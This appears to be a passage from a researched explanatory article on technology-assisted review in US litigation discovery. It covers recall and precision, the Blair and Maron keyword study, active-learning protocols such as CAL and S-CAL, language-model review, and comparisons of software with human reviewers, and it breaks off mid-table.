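# Technology-assisted review: using machines to check document collections too large to read

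## The problem: a duty to search more documents than anyone can read

Technology-assisted review (TAR) is the use of software to decide which documents in a large collection answer a legal request. Lawyers label some of the documents or write instructions for what to find, and the software ranks or classifies the rest, so people read only part of the collection. The practice developed in American civil litigation, where its earlier, machine-learning form was called predictive coding. A federal judge first formally approved its use in 2012. Companies also use TAR to answer document demands from the US agencies that review mergers.

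### Who asks, who searches and who pays

This duty arises in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents that the other side asks for. English courts call it disclosure. The side that wants documents, the requesting party, sends a written list of requests, such as one for every email about the testing of a certain brake. The other side, the producing party, searches its files and hands over a set of documents called the production. A document is responsive if it falls within a request. The producing party may withhold some responsive documents, chiefly privileged ones, such as confidential exchanges with its lawyers.

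American discovery is unusually broad. A party can ask for anything relevant if the request is proportional to the needs of the case. Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022), in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, compare this power to that of a government agency running an investigation. The producing party ordinarily pays for its own search. Reformers have long wanted to move some of that cost to the requesting party. *Good Faith in Discovery*, an essay on the federal rules, lists this among the changes rulemakers have already adopted, though the changes have apparently done little to reduce complaints.

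So the party that runs the search may be hurt by a good one, and it pays more the harder it looks. There are sensible reasons for this arrangement. The producing party knows where its files are, and few people would want an opponent reading everything they own to find the relevant part. But the requesting party then has to judge a search it did not see. It can question the people who kept the documents under oath, or ask the judge to order a fuller production. Guha and colleagues explain that confidentiality, privilege and the protection for lawyers' working papers can prevent it from finding out how the search worked.

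A party can abuse discovery without sophisticated software. Guha and colleagues cite a lawsuit against the gun-maker Remington by families of victims of the 2012 Sandy Hook shooting. According to the families' 2021 court filing, Remington promised thousands of relevant documents, then handed over more than 18,000 random cartoons and 15,000 images of people go-karting, riding dirt bikes and socialising.

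### What the lawyer signs

The main formal safeguard in US federal courts is Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires at least one lawyer to sign every response to a discovery request. A federal court explained in *Taylor v. Trigeno* (2024) that the signature certifies that, to the best of the lawyer's "knowledge, information, and belief formed after a reasonable inquiry", the response complies with the rules and existing law and serves no improper purpose.

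The rule also contains the words "complete and correct", but as McConnell (2019) pointed out on a blog for defence lawyers, they cover only disclosures, the basic information that each side must volunteer without a request. Guha and colleagues read too much into the phrase when they apply it to discovery in general. The standard for responding to a document request is a reasonable inquiry, so a lawyer who searched sensibly and missed things has not broken the rule.

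Courts have found some inquiries plainly unreasonable. In *Venator v. Interstate Res., Inc* (2016), a federal court in Georgia faulted defence lawyers who had passed the requests to the client's human resources manager. The manager ran an inadequate search alone, and the lawyers neither supervised it nor followed up. *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E Discovery*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, describes Branhaven, in which a plaintiff's lawyer signed before the plaintiff had obtained access to its email servers. The court made the plaintiff and the lawyer jointly liable for the resulting costs to the other side.

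In both cases, the central problem was an obvious lack of effort. It is much harder to judge whether a careful search found enough. Guha and colleagues note that sanctions for failing to comply with discovery remain rare, and suggest that this may be because nobody has a reliable way to measure compliance.

### Reading a million documents

Reviewers can be thorough by reading every document in a collection of a few thousand, but large disputes have too many for that. The Law Gazette reports that complex commercial cases in England routinely involve hundreds of thousands of documents, and often millions.

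A 2012 study by RAND, *Where the Money Goes* by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras, gives a rate for human reading. Junior and contract lawyers were judging documents on screen at more than 50 an hour, and the boldest claim for unaided review was about 100. Take 50:

1,000,000 documents ÷ 50 an hour = 20,000 hours = 2,500 reviewer-days of eight hours

That is about ten working years for one person, or ten weeks for a team of fifty. Doubling the speed to 100 an hour would halve the bill but leave only 36 seconds for each document. Pace and Zakaras calculate that a trained speed reader could skim about 600 words in that time, understanding roughly half of what they read, with no time left to think or click the button.

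Reviewers may not manage even fifty documents an hour when the legal question is hard. According to Keeling in *Results Are In*, 24 reviewers in a 2026 trial at the law firm Redgrave spent 1,123 hours on a set of about 45,000 documents about opioid marketing. That is at most 40 documents an hour. At that rate, a million documents would take more than 3,000 reviewer-days.

Most of the cost therefore comes from reading. Pace and Zakaras collected figures from 57 cases at eight very large companies and found that review typically took about 73% of the money spent on producing electronic documents, against 8% for collecting them and 19% for processing them. The companies were volunteers, not a representative sample, and the figures are old. Review still seems to be the largest expense, though. Guruli (2026), in *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review*, calls it the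 single most expensive part of discovery.

### How to score a search

If nobody will read every document, the parties need a way to describe how good a partial search was. The standard measures all come from one small table. Suppose a collection holds 10,000 documents, 500 of them responsive, and a search picks out 600.

| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search picked out | 400 | 200 | 600 |
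| Search set aside (the null set) | 100 | 9,300 | 9,400 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Richness is the share of the whole collection that is responsive, here 500 ÷ 10,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of all the responsive documents that the search found, here 400 ÷ 500, or 80%. Precision is the share of the documents found that are responsive, here 400 ÷ 600, or about 67%. Low recall hurts the requesting party, which never sees the responsive documents that the search missed. When precision is low, someone has to read more unresponsive documents, and if the producing party hands these over, they can make the important ones harder to find.

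It is easy to raise either measure if the other is allowed to fall. A producing party that marked all 10,000 documents responsive would miss nothing, so it would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 500 ÷ 10,000, or 5%, which is the richness of the collection. A party that marked only one, obviously responsive document would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.2%.

For this reason researchers often combine the two in a score called F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision:

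F1 = 2 × (recall × precision) ÷ (recall + precision)

The search in the table has an F1 of about 73%. Marking everything responsive scores under 10%, though the ordinary average of its 100% recall and 5% precision is 52.5%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a high F1 requires both high recall and high precision. F1 does not determine which of them matters more in a given case. A party looking for one decisive memo might gladly accept poor precision.

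Real collections often have a much lower share of responsive documents, or richness, than the one in the table. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports a richness of 7.3% for the Redgrave opioid documents. It also reports a range of 0.3% to 1.5%, with a median of 0.6%, for a well-known set of 2009 search tests on company email. At 0.6%, a person reading at random would go through about 167 documents for each responsive one.

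A searcher can work out precision by reading the 600 documents in the top row, but recall also depends on the 100 responsive documents in the bottom row, which sit unread among 9,300 others. Those 100 documents make up about 1% of the null set, a share called elusion. Whether a document is responsive is also always somebody's judgment. Grossman and Cormack (2018) stress in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* that recall and precision are always estimates, and that two estimates are comparable only if they were made under the same conditions.

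### Keyword search, and the test of 1985

Before software could learn from examples, lawyers searched large collections by keyword. A keyword search returns the documents that contain chosen terms, often combined, as in "brake AND test". As the volume of email grew in the 1990s and early 2000s, opposing lawyers began negotiating lists of search terms. They still use such lists, often to shrink a collection before anyone reviews it.

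*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) had already given good reason to be wary of keyword search. It tested keyword search with STAIRS, a commercial IBM product, on just under 40,000 documents, roughly 350,000 pages, that a large company had assembled for its defence in a real lawsuit. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) later identified the case as a $237 million suit over the building of BART, the San Francisco area's rapid transit system.

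The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned the requests into searches and sent back what they found, and the lawyers graded each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. If a lawyer wanted more, the paralegals revised the search and ran it again. A request was finished only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents to defend the case, so when they signed off on a request, they believed they had at least that share.

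Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be enormous. Instead, they sampled where missed documents were likely to be. If a search had asked for documents containing A and B and C and D, they drew samples from those containing A, B and C but not D, and from the other near misses. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that the documents came from outside their search results. The method gives an upper bound on recall, because any relevant documents in the unsampled parts of the collection would lower the true figure.

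Blair and Maron scored 40 requests and used the other 11 to check the method. Precision averaged 79%. Recall averaged 20%, ranging from 2.8% to 78.7% on individual requests. The lawyers had thought they were getting more than three-quarters of the relevant documents and were astonished to learn they were getting about a fifth.

Much of the trouble was vocabulary. One request concerned an accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" along with the names involved. Critics of the event used that word, but people who had been involved in it, and who were perhaps to blame, wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with the remark that everyone knew why they were there. This matters in a lawsuit because keyword searches may be most likely to miss documents written by the people most at fault. On another request, the paralegals used three search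 terms, and Blair and Maron found 26 more words and phrases that led to relevant documents. They traced one piece of equipment through four more names, spent over 40 hours searching, and stopped only because they ran out of time.

The size of the collection made the problem worse. A search for a single common word could return more than 10,000 documents, so searchers added words to narrow the results, and each added word also excluded relevant documents. In Blair and Maron's simple model of this loss, a search finds a relevant document only if the searcher thinks of every term and the document contains them all. Suppose each of those events has a probability of 0.7 and they are independent. A five-term search requires ten such events, so its recall is 0.7^10, or just under 3%. Real words are not independent, so the exact figure means little, but searches with four or five terms were not unusual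 in the test.

The searchers may be partly to blame, since some combination of words would in principle have retrieved nearly anything, and Blair and Maron found many of the missing documents with the same software. But they had decades of experience between them, and the whole test took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. Having the lawyers run the searches themselves didn't help much either. On five requests their average recall was 15.2%, against 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference small enough to be chance. Another critic, the information scientist Gerard Salton, argued that recall this low was typical of working systems and even rather good. If Salton was right, STAIRS compares better with other systems, but the lawyers' confidence looks just as misplaced.

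The study covers one case and one old search product, so the 20% figure is not a reliable estimate of what a modern search finds. I think the gap between how much the searchers believed they had found and how much they had actually found is more likely to apply elsewhere, because its cause has little to do with the software.

The lawyers saw only what the searches returned, and about four in five of those documents were relevant, so the work seemed to be going well. They could recognise an important document when they saw one, but they could not list from memory the ones the searches had missed. Blair uses the information scientist Don Swanson's term for this, the "fallacy of abundance", which means that finding a lot on a subject creates the impression that little remains hidden.

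Bad faith does not explain the shortfall either, because the lawyers were searching their own client's documents for their own use and had no reason to want the searches to fail. The case had just settled when the test began, which may have made the work less urgent. A lawyer in the same position answering an opponent's request could have sincerely signed a Rule 26(g) certificate.

Better software has not solved the problem. In the Redgrave trial, 24 reviewers worked with a program that learned from their decisions, and the team's own quality check indicated that they had found 100% of the responsive documents. One expert independently judged a random sample of the whole collection, which gave an estimate of 64%. According to Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, the team's check could not detect responsive documents that the reviewers had read and wrongly rejected.

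## How the software decides which documents matter

The program in the Redgrave trial learned from its reviewers' decisions, but like other review software, it worked on numbers computed from each document's text, not on the documents as the reviewers saw them. Several earlier steps determine which documents reach the software and how much of their text it receives.

### From files to numbers

The producing party first chooses custodians, the people whose files it will search, and copies their email, shared folders and messages. Software then computes a short digital fingerprint, or hash, for each file and removes exact duplicates, which have identical hashes. Next it extracts the text, using character recognition on scanned pages. Photographs, drawings and recordings yield little or no text, so people often have to handle them separately.

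The next step is culling, usually with search terms. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* (2026) reports that LinkedIn, defending an antitrust suit, had 19 custodians, two of whom alone held about 800 gigabytes of files. LinkedIn used 25 search strings, which left 204,444 documents for the review software.

Culling saves money, but later steps cannot recover the documents it removes. In *Evaluation of Seed Set Selection Approaches and Active Learning Strategies*, Mahoney, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used four collections from real legal matters in which lawyers had labelled every document. In the one collection labelled for responsiveness, the lawyers' 23 keywords matched about a fifth of the documents but only 34% of the responsive ones. If a party had culled with those keywords and then found 80% of the responsive documents that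 remained, it would have found 27% of all the responsive documents (0.34 × 0.80).

The software turns the remaining text into numbers. A simple method, called a bag of words, counts how often each word in the collection appears in each document, ignoring word order. Many systems also merge forms such as "tested" and "testing", and give extra weight to words that are rare in the collection, since "overheating" is a better clue to a document's subject than "meeting".

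The software can assess documents without using whole words. In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014), Cormack and Grossman cut text into overlapping four-character pieces, so "brake" became "brak" and "rake". They recorded only whether each piece was present, which gave about a million ones and zeros per document. They used only the first 30,000 characters of each document, roughly 5,000 words, so a damaging paragraph near the end of a long report would not have affected the report's score.

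### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A linear classifier gives each word a weight and scores a document by adding up the weights of the words in it. Suppose a request asks for documents about brake safety on a new car. Earlier labels have given "brake" a weight of 2, "test" a weight of 1 and "lunch" a weight of −2, and every other word has a weight of 0. Four emails remain unread:

| Email | Score at first | Score after a reviewer marks A responsive |
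|---|---|---|
| A: "Heron brake overheating again" | 2 | already read |
| B: "Driving test on Friday" | 1 | 1 |
| C: "Heron overheating, tell nobody" | 0 | 2 |
| D: "Lunch on Friday?" | −2 | −2 |

The reviewer reads A, the top-ranked email, and marks it responsive. A simple learning rule adds 1 to the weight of every word in a responsive email and subtracts 1 from the weight of every word in an unresponsive one. The weights of "Heron" and "overheating" therefore rise from 0 to 1, which brings C's score to 2 and puts it ahead of B.

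Nobody had told the software that Heron was the car's internal name, and C contains neither "brake" nor "test". Each document found can supply words that lead to the next, which helps with the vocabulary problem that Blair and Maron found in keyword search. But an email that said only "Call me, don't write" would share no words with A and would stay at 0.

Mistakes spread in the same way. If the reviewer had marked A unresponsive, C's score would have dropped to −2, the same as the lunch email's. Cameron points out that when a Redgrave reviewer wrongly rejected a document, the mistake went back into the program as training data.

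Real programs set all the weights together so that the scores fit the reviewers' labels as well as possible. Two common methods are the support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between responsive and unresponsive examples, and logistic regression, which converts a score s into an estimated probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s)

In logistic regression, a score of 0 gives a 50% probability that a document is relevant, and a score of 2 gives 88%. Logistic regression and support vector machines are both in use. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2024) compared a logistic regression tool with a support vector machine from a leading provider on the same documents in Irish litigation.

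### Which documents should people label?

The reviewer could reasonably have read a different email instead of A. C's score of 0 meant that the classifier was least certain about it, so labeling C might have improved the classifier more. The reviewer could also have picked an email at random. The main machine-learning protocols for TAR differ chiefly in how they choose which documents to review next.

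Simple passive learning trains on random documents, or on ones that the operator picks. The random version works like this:

1. Draw a random sample and have people label it.
2. Train the classifier on those labels and score the rest of the collection.
3. If the results look inadequate, label another random sample and train again.
4. When they look adequate, choose a cut-off score.
5. Have people read the documents above the cut-off and decide which are responsive.

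People read the training documents and everything above the cut-off, and the software alone rejects the rest. Some parties hand over the documents above the cut-off without reading them, apart from any check for privilege, so the software makes nearly all the decisions.

Simple active learning divides the work in the same way but lets the classifier choose most of its training documents:

1. Label a seed set found by keyword search, at random or both.
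2. Train the classifier and score the collection.
3. Label the documents whose scores are closest to the boundary, then train again.
4. Repeat until more labels would improve the classifier too little to justify their cost, a point called stabilisation.
5. Score the collection one last time, choose a cut-off and have people read the documents above it.

In uncertainty sampling, reviewers label the documents the classifier is least sure about, so they don't have to label ones it already sorts confidently. However, they work on borderline documents throughout the training period, and someone has to recognise when the classifier has stabilised and training can stop.

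Continuous active learning (CAL) has no separate training period. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, set out a version called AutoTAR, which *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) calls the most prominent of their CAL methods:

1. Find one responsive document by searching, or write a substitute from the wording of the request.
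2. Set the batch size to one.
3. Add 100 random documents to the training set, temporarily labelled "not relevant".
4. Train the classifier, then take those 100 documents out again.
5. Have people read and label the highest-scoring unread documents, up to the batch size.
6. Add these labels to the training set and increase the batch size by a tenth, rounded up.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until people have found enough responsive documents.

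A classifier needs examples of both responsive and non-responsive documents, and the 100 random documents serve as the non-responsive ones. In a collection with a richness of 0.6%, a random hundred will usually contain no responsive documents, and a new hundred replaces them in the next round anyway.

The growing batches save computing time, because with a batch size of one the software would have to rescore the whole collection after every document. Under AutoTAR's rule, batch sizes start at 1, 2, 3 and pass 1,000 documents in round 55. Small collections no longer need growing batches. For their 2026 analysis of the 45,004 Redgrave documents, Cormack and Grossman retrained the classifier after every decision.

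With CAL, a person reads every document before it goes into the production. The software decides only the order of review, but that order determines which documents are still unread when the reviewers stop, and those go into the null set.

That amount of reading becomes a problem when a huge collection contains a great many responsive documents. Cormack and Grossman (2016), in *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification*, offered an alternative called S-CAL, which learns from a fixed sample and then classifies the whole collection. Their patent, *Systems and methods for a scalable continuous active learning approach*, gives the steps:

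1. Draw a large random sample from the collection and find or write one responsive example.
2. Train the classifier as in AutoTAR and score the sample.
3. Take the highest-scoring documents as a batch. Have people label all of a small batch but only a random few from a large one.
4. Estimate how many responsive documents the batch holds and add that number to a running total.
5. Set the batch aside, increase the batch size by a tenth and repeat from step 2 until the sample runs out.
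6. Use the running total to estimate the richness of the collection, then find the cut-off score that should give the desired recall.
7. Score the whole collection and classify everything above the cut-off as responsive.

For example, if people read 30 documents from a batch of 500 and find 12 responsive, the batch is estimated to contain 12 × 500 ÷ 30, or 200, responsive documents. Growing the batches by about 10% each time also limits the labelling. Doubling the size of the sample adds only about seven batches, since 1.1^7 is close to 2. At 30 labels a batch, people read roughly 210 more documents, whatever the original sample size.

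People read only the documents they label, and S-CAL classifies the rest. A party can still have people read the documents that S-CAL classifies as responsive, but it then loses much of the saving.

### The 2014 comparison

When Cormack and Grossman published their 2014 study, many vendors sold simple passive learning, and some practitioners argued that training documents had to be random. The study tested CAL, simple active learning and simple passive learning on eight tasks. Four tasks came from search tests on company email that the US government's TREC programme ran in 2009, and four came from real legal matters. The collections held between about 290,000 and 1.1 million documents.

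Whenever a protocol needed a label, the program looked up the decision a reviewer had made in an earlier review, so no one reviewed documents for the experiment itself. Some of these decisions were wrong. In Matter A, only 31% of the documents the reviewer had marked responsive counted as responsive in the final answer key. Cormack and Grossman then counted how many documents people would have had to read, for training and review together, to reach 75% recall. CAL and simple active learning started from 1,000 documents found by keyword, and simple passive learning used random documents throughout.

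| Task | Richness | CAL | Simple active learning | Simple passive learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 0.34% | 6,000 | 7,000 | 56,000 |
| Accounting-rule transactions | 1.31% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 26,000 |
| Financial forecasts | 0.25% | 6,000 | 6,000 | 99,000 |
| Football and gambling | 1.22% | 11,000 | 13,000 | 35,000 |
| Matter A | 0.36% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| Matter B | 1.52% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
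| Matter C | 0.48% | 4,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Matter D | 3.92% | 18,000 | 18,000 | 37,000 |

Across the eight tasks, continuous active learning (CAL) required 75,000 documents, while simple passive learning required 365,000. The gap was widest on financial forecasts, where responsive documents were rarest, so a random sample was least useful for training the classifier.

Simple active learning's figures are almost as good as CAL's, but they depend on hindsight. Cormack and Grossman tried every size of training set and reported the best result, as they did for simple passive learning, whereas a real team has to guess the best size. In Matter A, a team that stopped training after 2,000 documents would have had to read 210,000 in total. The total would have been 42,000 if it had stopped after 5,000, and 12,000 if it had stopped after 8,000.

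These results should be read with caution. Cormack and Grossman were testing a method they had helped develop and later patented versions of. In the four real matters, the answer key was the set of documents the original review had found and produced, so any responsive document that review had missed counted as unresponsive. No collection had a richness above 4%, and Cormack and Grossman expected CAL's advantage over passive learning to shrink in richer ones. Still, a gap of nearly five to one over the eight tasks is large, especially since the losing methods had the benefit of hindsight.

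Mahoney and colleagues later showed that training on top-ranked documents is less useful when people don't intend to read everything they produce. They measured the share of the collection that was either in the training set or above the cut-off when recall reached 75%. In a search for privileged communications among 277,412 documents, training on top-ranked documents eventually reduced this share to 13.6%, and training on documents near the cut-off reduced it to 13.3%, which is practically the same.

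The methods differed in how many documents people had to label to get there. The top-ranked method needed 148 rounds, or about 37,500 labels, so people had read nearly the whole 13.6% themselves. The near-cut-off method needed 37 rounds, or about 9,750 labels, and the classifier labelled the other 27,000 or so documents. CAL therefore works well for reading the responsive documents quickly, but it is slow at training a classifier that will make decisions by itself. Cormack and Grossman had similarly found in 2014 that uncertainty sampling was better if training stopped well before the review did.

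### How much the seed set matters

Lawyers have argued a good deal about how to choose seed sets. Those who favoured random selection worried that choosing documents by keyword would teach the software the lawyers' own assumptions, so it would never find kinds of documents they hadn't thought of.

Random samples can also miss a whole type of responsive document. In an example from the 2014 study, a collection holds a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, and 1% of each are responsive. A random training set of 1,100 documents would include about 100 spreadsheets, with a 37% chance that none of them is responsive. The classifier might then learn that spreadsheets are not responsive.

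In the 2014 experiments, starting CAL from a random seed set rather than a keyword one made little difference on seven of the eight tasks. On the eighth, finding financial forecasts, the 1,000 random documents included only two responsive ones, and the simulated reviewer had to read 637,000 documents to reach 75% recall, compared with 6,000 using the keyword seed set.

The keyword searches that worked well as seeds were often poor at finding responsive documents on their own. In Matter C, a query of 46 terms found only 26% of the responsive documents, and more than 97% of what it returned was irrelevant. CAL seeded with this query still reached 75% recall after 4,000 documents. If the party had used the query to cull the collection, recall could not have exceeded 26%.

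In 2015, Cormack and Grossman started AutoTAR from a single seed document, which was the top result of a keyword search, a random responsive document or a text made from the request itself. On each of the four email tasks, the number of documents reviewed to reach 75% recall differed by no more than 500 between the best and worst seeds. Chance differences between runs were larger than any consistent difference between kinds of seed. On a few other topics, AutoTAR got stuck and found almost no responsive documents, but a reviewer would notice this quickly and could try another seed.

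Mahoney and colleagues also found that the choice of seed set usually had a small effect, which faded as training continued. It mattered more when reviewers labelled only top-ranked documents, and in the collection with the lowest richness (3.6%). In that collection, keyword and clustering methods beat random seeds in the early rounds. The main danger therefore seems to be starting with too few responsive examples. A later section discusses whether a party could bias the training on purpose.

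### Written instructions instead of labels

Language-model review replaces the labels with a written description. Relativity's *Developing prompt criteria*, a 2026 guide from the company whose software both sides of the Redgrave trial used, recommends roughly this procedure:

1. Summarise the case and explain any unusual names, abbreviations or code words.
2. State in five to ten sentences what makes a document relevant and what rules it out.
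3. Run these criteria on 50 documents that people have already labelled, some relevant and some not.
4. Find out why the model and the people disagreed, and revise the wording.
5. Repeat until the results reasonably match, then test on 50 more documents.
6. Run the criteria on the larger collection.

The instructions can total at most 15,000 characters. Relativity advises against pasting in the original request for documents, which is often too long and complicated to give good results, so somebody has to summarise it. The software then uses that summary to judge which documents are responsive.

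A language model could probably connect "overheating" with brake safety without any labelled examples. But according to Relativity's *aiR for Review*, the model judges each document independently, without learning from earlier ones, so reading email A would not help it understand "Heron" in email C. The user has to know the code name and explain it, or discover it while testing the criteria.

For each document, the tool returns a predicted category and a score: 4 for highly relevant, 3 for relevant, 2 for borderline, and 1 or 0 for not relevant. Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results* explains that it also returns a written rationale, a counterargument against its own prediction, and up to five quotations from the document. A reviewer would learn much less from a word weight. But the rationale is also generated text, so a reviewer has to compare it with the document to know whether it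 is right.

The same inputs can give slightly different scores on different runs. Relativity says these shifts are usually one level, for instance from not relevant (1) to borderline (2), and that large jumps are rare. But that one-level shift can still decide whether a party produces the document.

Some documents get no judgment. The tool accepts extracted text between 0.05 and 300 kilobytes, but Relativity warns that many documents above 150 kilobytes will fail. The software also checks whether the model's quotations appear in the document and marks suspected fabrications as errors. Failed documents get a score of −1, and someone must run them again, read them or decide what else to do.

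Relativity's guide to writing criteria, as of September 2026, says that the tool processes only extracted text, but a product overview from the same month says that it also analyses images. A party with many scanned drawings or photographs would need to test whether the tool can analyse them.

LinkedIn used the tool to make the final decision on whether each of its 204,444 documents was responsive. ComplexDiscovery reports that the tool had no seed or training set and that people were to check samples from each category.

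### Costs and control

Cameron reports that in the Redgrave trial, the language-model review took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while the human team's review took 1,123 hours. These figures don't include the cost of the software. When Cormack and Grossman asked, Relativity would not tell them how many documents a subscription covers or what it charges for additional documents.

S-CAL may be a better comparison for the language model, since both can classify documents nobody has read. Cormack and Grossman ran S-CAL on the Redgrave documents with 2,000 of the reviewers' labels. The team read about 40 documents an hour, so those labels represent about 50 hours of reading. Preparing the text took less than an hour on ordinary hardware, and training and running the classifier took eight seconds.

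The gap in review effort between CAL and S-CAL becomes much larger as the collection grows. The Redgrave documents came from an archive of 1.4 million. If the whole archive had the same richness of 7.3%, it would hold about 102,000 responsive documents. The S-CAL patent reports that in a 2015 set of TREC tests, a standard version of CAL consistently passed 90% recall once people had read 1,000 documents more than twice the number of responsive ones. For this archive, that would mean reading about 205,000 documents, which would take more than 5,000 hours at the Redgrave pace. S-CAL might still need only a few thousand labels. In the 2016 study, a fixed amount of training worked on collections of thousands to millions of documents.

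| Method | What makes it expensive | What the user can adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Simple passive learning | Large training samples, and reading everything above the cut-off | Sample size and cut-off score |
| Simple active learning | The same, usually with fewer training documents | Seed set, end of training and cut-off score |
| CAL | Reading every responsive document | When to stop |
| S-CAL | A limited number of labels | Sample size, labels per batch and target recall |
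| Language-model review | Writing and testing criteria, then running the model on every document | Wording of the criteria and a few cut-off points |

Language-model review gives its user less control over the cut-off than a classifier does. A classifier ranks the whole collection by score, so a party can aim for 75% recall, see how many documents that would include, and then try 85%. With the language model, Cormack and Grossman found only two usable cut-offs in the Redgrave data. One kept the documents scored relevant or highly relevant, and the other added the borderline documents and the errors. They saw no principled way to choose between them.

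Written criteria are easier to adjust by subject. In a case Relativity describes, the team sorted 46 document requests into 10 topics and wrote a prompt for each. Every document then got a score for each topic, so the team could see which prompt found nothing and which was too broad. These topic scores may be less dependable than a single judgment of relevance. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026), Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested the tool on 1,600 documents from a real matter and found that its accuracy on individual issues often depended on their nuances.

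Lawyers often change their minds about what is responsive because of something they have just read. In a CAL review, they can correct the affected labels, and the ranking adjusts as they continue. With a language model, they can rewrite one sentence of the criteria, which is quicker, but they then have to pay to run the model on every document again.

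## What experiments comparing machines with human reviewers found

To compare software with human reviewers, researchers need an answer key, which has to come from people judging the documents. People disagree about which documents are responsive far more than lawyers tend to assume, so many disputes about which method is better depend on whose judgments the researchers treated as correct.

### How often reviewers agree

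The usual measure of agreement is overlap, or the Jaccard index. It is the number of documents that both reviewers marked responsive, divided by the number that at least one of them marked responsive. Suppose two lawyers read the same 1,000 documents. Each marks 100 responsive, and 60 documents are on both lists. Together they marked 140, so their overlap is 60 ÷ 140, or 43%. They also agree about the 860 documents that neither marked. Counting those would raise their agreement to 92%, but only because most of the collection has nothing to do with the request.

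If a researcher uses the first lawyer's list as the answer key, the second lawyer's recall and precision are both 60%, because the second lawyer found 60 of the 100 documents on that list. A program that copied all of the second lawyer's decisions would get the same scores. Both lawyers may have been careful, since the request may have two reasonable readings.

Real reviewers often agree less than this. In their 2026 paper on the Redgrave trial, Cormack and Grossman list published overlaps between professional reviewers of 0.158 to 0.350. A state archivist who judged the same records at different times had overlaps of 0.602 to 0.806 between those judgments, depending on the category of record. If the archivist's two lists were the same length, an overlap of 0.602 would mean that the later list had about 75% recall against the earlier one.

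The computer scientist Ellen Voorhees found some of the highest overlaps between different people's judgments when she compared information-retrieval professionals on 49 search topics. The overlaps ranged from 42% to 49%, according to *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011). Voorhees concluded that a search system could not in practice expect to beat 65% recall at 65% precision, because people do no better when measured against each other. But a system can pass that limit if it learns from the same person who will later judge its results.

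### One set of decisions, two scores

In 2010, Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot published an early comparison of software with human reviewers. They used documents that lawyers had reviewed for the US Justice Department during the merger of Verizon and MCI. Two teams of professional reviewers independently judged a random sample of 5,000 documents, and two service providers used software to classify the collection.

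Teams A and B disagreed about 1,487 of the 5,000 documents. Their overlap was 28.1%, which implies that they agreed on only about 580 responsive ones. Oot, who was a senior Verizon litigator as well as one of the researchers, decided the disputed documents. This produced an answer key made up of Oot's decisions and the ones on which A and B had agreed. The other possible key was the original production to the Justice Department. Grossman and Cormack worked out the scores under both:

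| Team | Recall, adjudicated key | Precision, adjudicated key | Recall, original production | Precision, original production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (people) | 77.1% | 60.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| B (people) | 83.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 18.3% |
| C (software) | – | – | 45.8% | 27.1% |
| D (software) | – | – | 52.7% | 29.5% |

Team A's decisions are the same in every column, yet its recall drops from 77% to 49% when the key changes. The adjudicated key probably overstates the accuracy of the two human teams, because it counted them as right whenever they agreed. The original production also has a weakness. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Humans Against the Machines* that it combined the decisions of more than 200 lawyers, who presumably disagreed with each other as much as other reviewers do.

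The software was not scored against the adjudicated key because one of the two providers had used some of the key's decisions to build its classifier. Against the original production, the software had about the same recall as the human teams and somewhat better precision. That gain in precision is much smaller than the difference between the two keys, so it does not show that the software was more accurate. The study does support the more modest claim it was designed to test, that the software reproduced the first review about as well as a second human review did. If a human review counts as a reasonable search, it is hard to explain why the software's review would not.

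### The 2011 study

Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study went further and became the standard evidence for TAR. The federal judge who approved the practice in 2012 relied on it heavily. Its data came from the 2009 TREC tests, in which eleven teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. There were seven mock document requests, and each team took on up to four of them. TREC then made the answer key as follows:

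1. Reviewers judged a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. Some were volunteer law students, and others were lawyers at professional review companies.
2. The teams saw these judgments and could appeal against any they thought wrong.
3. A senior lawyer called the topic authority decided the appeals. Every judgment that nobody appealed stood.

Grossman and Cormack treated the judgments of the reviewers in step 1 as a manual review of the whole collection and scored them against the final key. They compared the results with those of two of the eleven teams. The University of Waterloo team had answered four requests using keyword searches followed by active learning, and its members read every document before submitting it. H5, a commercial legal search firm, had answered one request by reading 20,000 documents and writing many very narrow queries.

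| Request | Documents read with TAR | Recall, TAR | Recall, manual | Precision, TAR | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 6,145 | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Accounting-rule transactions | 12,646 | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
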